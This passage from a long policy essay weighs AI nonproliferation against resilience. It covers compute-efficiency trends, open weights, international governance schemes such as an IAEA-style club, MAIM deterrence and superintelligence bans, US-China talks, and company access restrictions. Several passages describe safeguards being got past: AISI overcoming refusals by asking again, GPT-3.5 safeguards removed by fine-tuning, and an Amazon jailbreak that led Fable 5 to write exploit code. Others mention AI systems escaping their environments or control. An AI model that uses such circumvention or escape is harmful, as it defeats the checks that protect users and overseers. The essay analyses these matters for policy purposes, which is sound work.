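At the slowest rate, inspectors looking for large clusters would have a few years. At the fastest, after three years a single chip could do the job in about two weeks, though it would be rash to assume that rate could last that long. Faster chips would lower all these numbers further.

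Epoch's table of models helps explain the disagreement. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, outscored the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the training compute, a gain in efficiency of nearly threefold a year. But Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly outscored xAI's Grok 4, which was only half a year older, with about 1/86 of the estimated compute. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Grok 4 may have used its compute unusually inefficiently, so the comparison is weak evidence about the general trend. Distillation can also make progress look faster than it is, because a developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that someone else paid for. A group without access to the strongest models might therefore improve more slowly.

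Legal thresholds have the same problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. After about two years of threefold yearly gains, a developer could match the 10²⁶-operation run while staying below that threshold.

Some improvements don't need a new large training run. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run (announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A regime that checked only the largest training runs could miss such an upgrade, even with perfect chip records.

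Running a finished model gets easier too. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

### Why a lead does not keep a danger scarce

The companies with the most chips also benefit from better methods, and they use the savings to train more capable models. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

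A government that cares about staying ahead could be satisfied with this, since its companies still led. But if a score of 150 had been enough to help a novice make a dangerous virus, anyone could have downloaded a model with that ability less than nine months after it first appeared, and the virus would have been just as dangerous even though better models existed.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, bases her criticism of nonproliferation on this difference. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates "frontier targets", which concern the most advanced systems at any given time, from "fixed-capability targets", which concern the ability to do a particular harmful thing. Chip controls can help with frontier targets, because the leading developers need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.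 Hacking a power grid and engineering smallpox are fixed-capability targets, so Toner expects controls aimed at terrorists to become more invasive and less effective.

To show how this differs from the nuclear case, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

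Her distinction suggests that limiting the number of frontier developers could work for much longer than limiting the number of people who have a model with a particular dangerous skill.

### Using a delay to adapt

Toner agrees with proponents of restriction that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. She disagrees only with their view that nonproliferation is the way to deal with this. She proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

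For cyberattacks, she suggests helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure rework their security, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She says these are sketches and that she is not an expert in either field.

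A government can lengthen the buffer at either end. It can delay a capability from becoming widely available, and Toner supports limited measures to do so, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private. It can also start preparing earlier by forecasting better. For example, companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks related to biological weapons. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, when she wrote, because OpenAI had said that its models were close to it.

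Toner's answer is more specific than that of the critics in AI Frontiers, who suggest using the time gained from export controls to extend a technological lead or capture more of the market.

She accepts that her strategy may fail. The buffer may be too short, or a new technique may suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, as GLM-5.3's post-training suggests is possible. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help if an AI system escaped human control because, she writes, societies have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than their makers.

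### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Some researchers would put most of the effort into resilience. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

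In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make things worse. According to Velikov's summary of the essay, they object to nonproliferation because it creates single points of failure and concentrates power.

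The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects that nonproliferation depends on one chokepoint, which a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could remove. If governments had relied on that chokepoint and neglected other defences, its failure would do more damage. Resilience spreads defences among many organisations, so that one failure does not expose everyone.

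Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to escalate. Since open models are only months behind closed ones, a government that seriously wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict published weights and probably access to capable closed models too, through licences that let officials decide which models companies may release. They ask supporters of strong intervention to say where they would stop. They don't oppose every measure, and think testing models before release could give defenders more time.

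Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches other software for flaws. Programs called fuzzers, for example, feed an application many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. For years, such tools have been better than unaided people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had an advantage because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough and that 15-year-olds once brought down major websites.

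This precedent is encouraging, but it depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker could use these fixes to find the flaws before the fixes protected anyone. Delivering updates faster would help and would not require limiting AI.

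Governments have not already made societies more resilient, despite the benefits, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak government for this. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and companies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This makes restriction tempting, but their explanation also weakens their case, because if the US government is as bad at such work as they say, it may waste whatever time the lag provides.

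### When the defence takes longer than the delay

How much a delay helps depends on how long the defence takes to build. If both clocks start when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability, then

*exposed period = time needed to build the defence − delay before the ability spreads*

A seven-month lag is more than enough for a company that needs three months to repair its software. But if a defence against engineered viruses takes three years, the same lag leaves 29 months in which many people could have the ability and society would not be ready. Restrictions that added another year would cut that period to 17 months.

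The strongest reason to keep some capabilities scarce, even if the limit must eventually fail, is that defences may be slow to arrive. Vaccines that work against many pathogens may take many years to develop, and attackers may keep the advantage indefinitely for some harms. Until defences are ready, the number of holders matters as much as the formula for combined risk implies, because one successful attack could start a pandemic.

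Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker needs not only information but also materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can act now by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who use no AI. This is a good reason to start immediately, but these barriers have weak points too. An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen its orders, and better AI might make up for some of the missing skill. Like the chokepoint that Kapoor and Narayanan criticise, screening works only while nearly every supplier takes part.

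The two approaches are compatible, and their supporters disagree mostly about how much restriction is worth the drawbacks. Toner notes that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two and time for defenders to prepare, which is close to her own view. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception because, by her reading, they want to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

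### The dispute over open weights

Publishing model weights is the way of spreading AI that governments could most easily stop, at least in their own countries, so people argue about it most fiercely.

Open weights have benefits, as AISI acknowledges. A hospital or ministry can run a model on its own machines without sending data to a foreign company, adapt it to local needs, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety researchers can study the model's internals. An open model can also be cheap, for criminals as well as for legitimate users. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, V4-Pro cost AISI's testers an estimated $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

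The objection is that publication is permanent, so the company can no longer monitor or ban users, improve the model's safeguards or withdraw it. The refusals trained into the model offer little protection. AISI met few refusals in its tests and got past those by asking again. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their use for weapons of mass destruction, and that an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough.

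Defenders of openness can point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when the company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes the systems that stopped that attack could fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both may be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

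Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction can move risk elsewhere without reducing it. Gomes cites a count of only 30 countries that have public cloud regions with the graphics chips AI needs. Most countries cannot train a frontier model. If they lose access to open weights and get no supervised alternative, they will depend more on foreign companies, turn to suppliers outside Western rules, or use AI through informal channels that nobody audits.

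The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people get around restrictions on chips and chatbots, but not that a ban on publishing the most dangerous weights would leave the world with as much risk as before, particularly if smaller models remained available.

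Gomes also argues that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness, because closed models have it too. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by retraining it on ten examples through the company's own service. This is a problem, but a company can inspect what customers submit to such a service, or close it, and it has no such control over weights that someone has downloaded.

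Gomes would leave weights widely available and rely on controls built into the chips, which an international body like the IAEA would help oversee. If this worked, it would preserve much of the benefit of openness, but it would not cover the chips people already own, as Gomes acknowledges. Because smaller models keep catching up with earlier frontier models, those chips will be able to run increasingly dangerous models for as long as they last.

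## Who would be allowed to hold such systems

Chip registers and bans on publishing weights leave open the political question of which states or companies may hold the most powerful autonomous AI systems, and who can stop others from holding them. Most answers resemble one of the four arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Who holds the systems | Who inspects | Who enforces | Why a state might accept |
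|---|---|---|---|---|
| International monopoly | One international body | The body's own staff | The UN or its strongest members | Its rivals would not have the systems either |
| Club with a bargain | A few approved states and companies | National regulators, checked by an international agency | Members, by refusing to sell chips | It gets chips and a share of the benefits |
| Mutual deterrence | Rival powers | Each power's intelligence services | Each power, by sabotage | Nobody asks for its consent |
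| Ban | Nobody | National and international inspectors | Courts at home, sanctions or force abroad | It fears the systems more than it wants them |

Some proposals combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, pair deterrence with shared controls on chips.

### An international monopoly

In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international monopoly on the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. A committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a group of consultants to design the scheme. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power authority in Tennessee, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

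The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still do harmless work under licence, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes. The report rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors. If countries could legally mine and enrich uranium, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with it, and a government that changed its mind would already have most of what it needed to build bombs.

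Cheating would then be easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would do its own research so that its staff understood the technology as well as anyone trying to cheat. It would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, that would alert the other countries, which would still have plants on their own soil.

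The scheme needed a clear line between dangerous and harmless work, and the consultants were partly wrong about where it lay. They thought plant operators could "denature" plutonium by mixing in isotopes that made it hard to use in a bomb. But in 1962, the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much more of those isotopes than weapons-grade plutonium.

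President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and that the veto stay.

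Either order of steps would have left one side vulnerable. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

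Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. Soon after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical schemes, but that some of this support will be shallow or cynical. They also think that secrecy probably did harm, and that policymakers seem to have improvised more than they followed a grand strategy.

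In Boudreaux and colleagues' account, the superpowers agreed to the NPT once they were vulnerable to each other, which helps to explain the timing. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, so there was no shared vulnerability. By 1968 there was, but five countries had arsenals that they would not give up, and the treaty let them keep them. An AI monopoly could pose the same problem. Before anyone has a superintelligence, the leader may see little reason to share, and afterwards it may be too late to persuade it to.

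A monopoly would end the race between developers, but it would concentrate power more than any other arrangement. It would also lose much of the simplicity that attracted Acheson and Lilienthal. Under their plan, any unauthorised nuclear plant would be a violation, whereas a large data centre outside the Authority's control might be either serving customers or training a dangerous model. To treat every unauthorised data centre as a violation, the Authority would have to control most of the world's large-scale computing.

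### A club that trades chips for inspection

In May 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested an authority like the IAEA for any AI project above some threshold of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Robichaud objected that people don't agree on which AI activities are dangerous. Creating an inspectorate also doesn't give anyone a reason to accept inspection. The IAEA opened in 1957, but most states accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only because of the bargain in the NPT.

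Several writers have suggested such a bargain. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and jointly stop non-members from undercutting these efforts, for instance through export controls on chips.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, "NPT+", combines nonproliferation with agreed norms about how the holders may use their systems. They argue that this is the only kind of multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. They suspect that it might not be enough for AI, so they consider an international monopoly as well.

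Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a more detailed plan, with four institutions that build on one another:

- **Domestic regulation.** Developers notify their government before a very large training run. Later they must submit a safety case, as the operators of a nuclear plant do, and eventually they need permission both to train and to release a model.
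- **An International AI Agency.** It harmonises the national rules and checks that governments apply them, and it also promotes research and shares benefits. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Only countries whose regulation the agency has certified may import the most advanced chips.
- **An allied partnership.** The United States, its allies and their companies train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites.

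The Secure Chips Agreement provides the bargain, and it depends on chips being scarce. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each nuclear good that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, so only the largest companies and states could attempt one.

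His plan assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and he says the four institutions would be "much less motivating" otherwise. The rapid gains in training efficiency are therefore a serious problem for the plan. A club that withheld the chips for the biggest training run of 2030 could still fail to withhold the smaller number needed to train a model as dangerous as today's best. He also expects that building the institutions could take years or decades.

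China is the hardest case because it is the country most able to do without the club's chips. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, offering chips could still secure some Chinese cooperation, but the offer will become less attractive each year as Chinese chips improve.

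The United States would also have trouble meeting the club's conditions. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required American developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later order, Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The country with the most control over advanced chips would therefore be demanding that other countries adopt regulation it rejects for itself. The NPT survived a similar double standard for decades, but its nuclear-armed members had at least promised to disarm.

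Belfield argues that an allied partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by a single company or country. But his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, after the allies have absorbed the remaining projects. The Chinese government could easily mistake the earlier phases for a bid for dominance.

### Rivals who threaten sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, Beijing would respond to such a bid by wrecking it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM less as a proposal than as the situation in which the AI powers already find themselves. Their argument needs five things to be true:

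- A state that gained sole control of superintelligence, or built one and lost control of it, would endanger the survival of every other state.
- Rivals could tell that a state was making the attempt while there was still time to stop it.
- They could stop it fairly easily.
- They would rather take the risk of attacking than let the attempt go ahead.
- The state making the attempt would know all this and hold back.

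In support of the first premise, they describe weapons that a superintelligence might produce. Some would give a state great power over its neighbours without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Others would undermine deterrence. For example, AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers might let one country destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike. These are only possibilities, but a government could be alarmed by them without being certain they would happen.

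The second premise is weaker, because a rival can see a data centre from space but not what its chips are doing. The most important step might also be a new training method that leaves no visible trace. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. A state that wanted to treat this as the point that justifies sabotage might struggle to tell when it had been reached, since AI can take over research gradually and the change would look much like ordinary work from outside the building.

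Sabotage is probably easy in the narrow sense that an intruder could corrupt a training run or a missile could destroy the cooling equipment. But the effect may not last, because a developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and resume training from the last saved version. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 had a similar drawback. They damaged the plants but left inspectors unable to say where all the enriched uranium was.

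The historical evidence on whether states would attack is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They use these cases to show how fear can lead people to consider extreme measures. But the United States attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China and the United States can, so attacking each other's AI projects would be far more dangerous than those raids were.

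The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a government that does nothing stays safe as long as the other side also does nothing. Under MAIM, a government may have to attack first, in peacetime, based on an intelligence estimate. Waiting for certainty may leave it too late to act, but attacking on weak evidence may start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

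Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They say that defining the thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects are among the problems that have no tidy technical solution. To keep MAIM stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would escalate and to put data centres far from cities. They also want states to let each other see some of what happens inside the data centres, which requires much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

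In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of MAIM in an essay called *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends deterrence by comparing it with the alternatives. That is a reasonable standard, since a treaty only works if governments sign it, while a government can threaten sabotage without anyone's permission. But the comparison supports MAIM as a fallback if agreement fails, and doesn't show that governments should rely on it. MAIM also offers little protection against dangers from a company or terrorist group that no government is watching.

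### A ban on building superintelligence

Some campaigners want nobody to hold the most dangerous systems. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year prohibition on superintelligence. It would also forbid some systems that could lead to superintelligence, including AI systems that improve other AI systems and ones that can break out of the environment their developers run them in.

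In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring.

These limits are very strict. The ceiling is about a twentieth of the compute that trained GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 290 H100s could reach it in 100 days. Sixteen would take about five years, which explains the cluster limit, since a cluster too small to be monitored could not break the ban quickly.

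Better training methods would still undermine the ban. If training became three times as efficient each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. With sixfold yearly gains, the same reduction would take about two and a half years. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This prohibition is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can find a few hundred chips more easily than a few people working out a better algorithm.

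The other difficulty is states that refuse to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A ban and MAIM may therefore both ultimately rely on bombing. But under a ban everyone would know the rule beforehand, so a state would be less likely to attack, or be attacked, by mistake. Those who proposed the ban concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

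In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the department's head would adjust every year, according to The Standard. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, so the pause would also cover post-training upgrades like GLM-5.3.

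Afterwards, developers would need government authorisation, and the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its assets and its permission to operate. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the maximum prison sentence of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

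The proposal's summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover models already on sale. It is also a much lower bar than the usual meaning of the word, which is a system that far surpasses people. A law with prison terms would need a more precise definition that specifies which tasks count and who judges the results.

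Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies support it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* reports that Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. Even if the bill passed, it would bind only the United States. It would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy, but Congress cannot make other governments agree to one.

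OpenAI now proposes something between a ban and ordinary regulation. In a blog post on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked the industry to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and to raise the limit as safeguards improve. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Before crossing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

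OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using other tests together with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity measures what a model has learned more directly than a count of operations does. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models.

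In 2023, OpenAI's founders imagined an international authority with inspectors. InfoCom notes that the new proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. That is a large omission, because OpenAI argues for common standards on the grounds that a cautious company loses ground if its rivals aren't cautious too. OpenAI gives as an example the pause it began in September in training and testing its most capable models. If the limits were voluntary, the most cautious companies would still have this problem.

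### How far governments have gone

All of these arrangements except deterrence would require the United States and China to agree, and so far they have mostly agreed to talk. They held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

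The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if one country's agents escaped and attacked the other's networks. It falls short of the notices of new training runs that Schmidt wanted. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would help with any later agreement, because the two countries could not limit a capability they measured differently.

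Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also met separately for the November round of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, the most specific result of the talks. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and mentioned no military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi had already agreed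 with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The rule would also govern how states use AI without limiting who holds it.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That position seems to rule out an international agency with powers of its own.

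The chip dispute makes a bargain even harder to reach. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

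## Restricting access to a model instead of banning it

The United States and China are a long way from agreeing on who may hold the most powerful AI systems. Meanwhile, a company that has one can decide who uses it and for what. Users send questions to the company's computers and receive only the answers, much as a power station's customers receive electricity but not the fuel. The company can therefore offer an ability to some customers, refuse it to others, and withdraw it later. It loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, because others can then run the model on their own computers.

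### How companies limit access

The simplest method is to offer the model only to customers the company has chosen. To serve more people than it can pick one by one, a company can check identities. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security workers, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with looser limits on security work. OpenAI still forbids vetted users from stealing data, making or spreading malware, or testing systems without authorisation.

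The public gets a version that refuses more requests. Besides the refusals trained into the model, it has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. Classifiers have difficulty with security work because a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may type the same request. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards, may then unlock only requests in that margin. Worse jailbreaks unlock a particular harmful ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities.

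Refusals alone will not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier might still block the request, or the company might notice the attempts and ban the account.

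### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because of its skill at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic set out its evidence in a 244-page model card, the first it had published for a model that was not on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that the model's jump in hacking ability was among the largest it had seen.

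Anthropic made the decision itself. It gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. By early June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was by then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

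Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws after they are found. It also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced security tools. Only two hundred organisations had access, so the restriction excluded most of these defenders as well as attackers.

Anthropic still restricts access, but in a different form. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, with fewer. Only a week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release abilities like those of Mythos to everyone. It therefore made Fable 5 refuse most of the dangerous work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement in late November, with one version for vetted security teams and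 life scientists and another for the public.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

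The Commerce Department based the order on export controls. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the order could apply to Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export-control powers for such a purpose. The legal theory looks bold, because foreign customers received only answers, not the weights, and the department's earlier advice on rented computing power supported the opposite view.

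Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, describes the jailbreak as a way into Mythos 5 and says it made the White House worry about Chinese access. Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak exposed any ability unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

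If those tests are right, a Chinese company already had whatever the order kept from China. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, and its tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything the same trick might unlock. The government's case is even harder to assess because, by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the concern and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

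The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of them, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

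By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to future models, computing power for testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the model was too dangerous for foreigners on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June.

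### The hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra without a government order. On 1 September it announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

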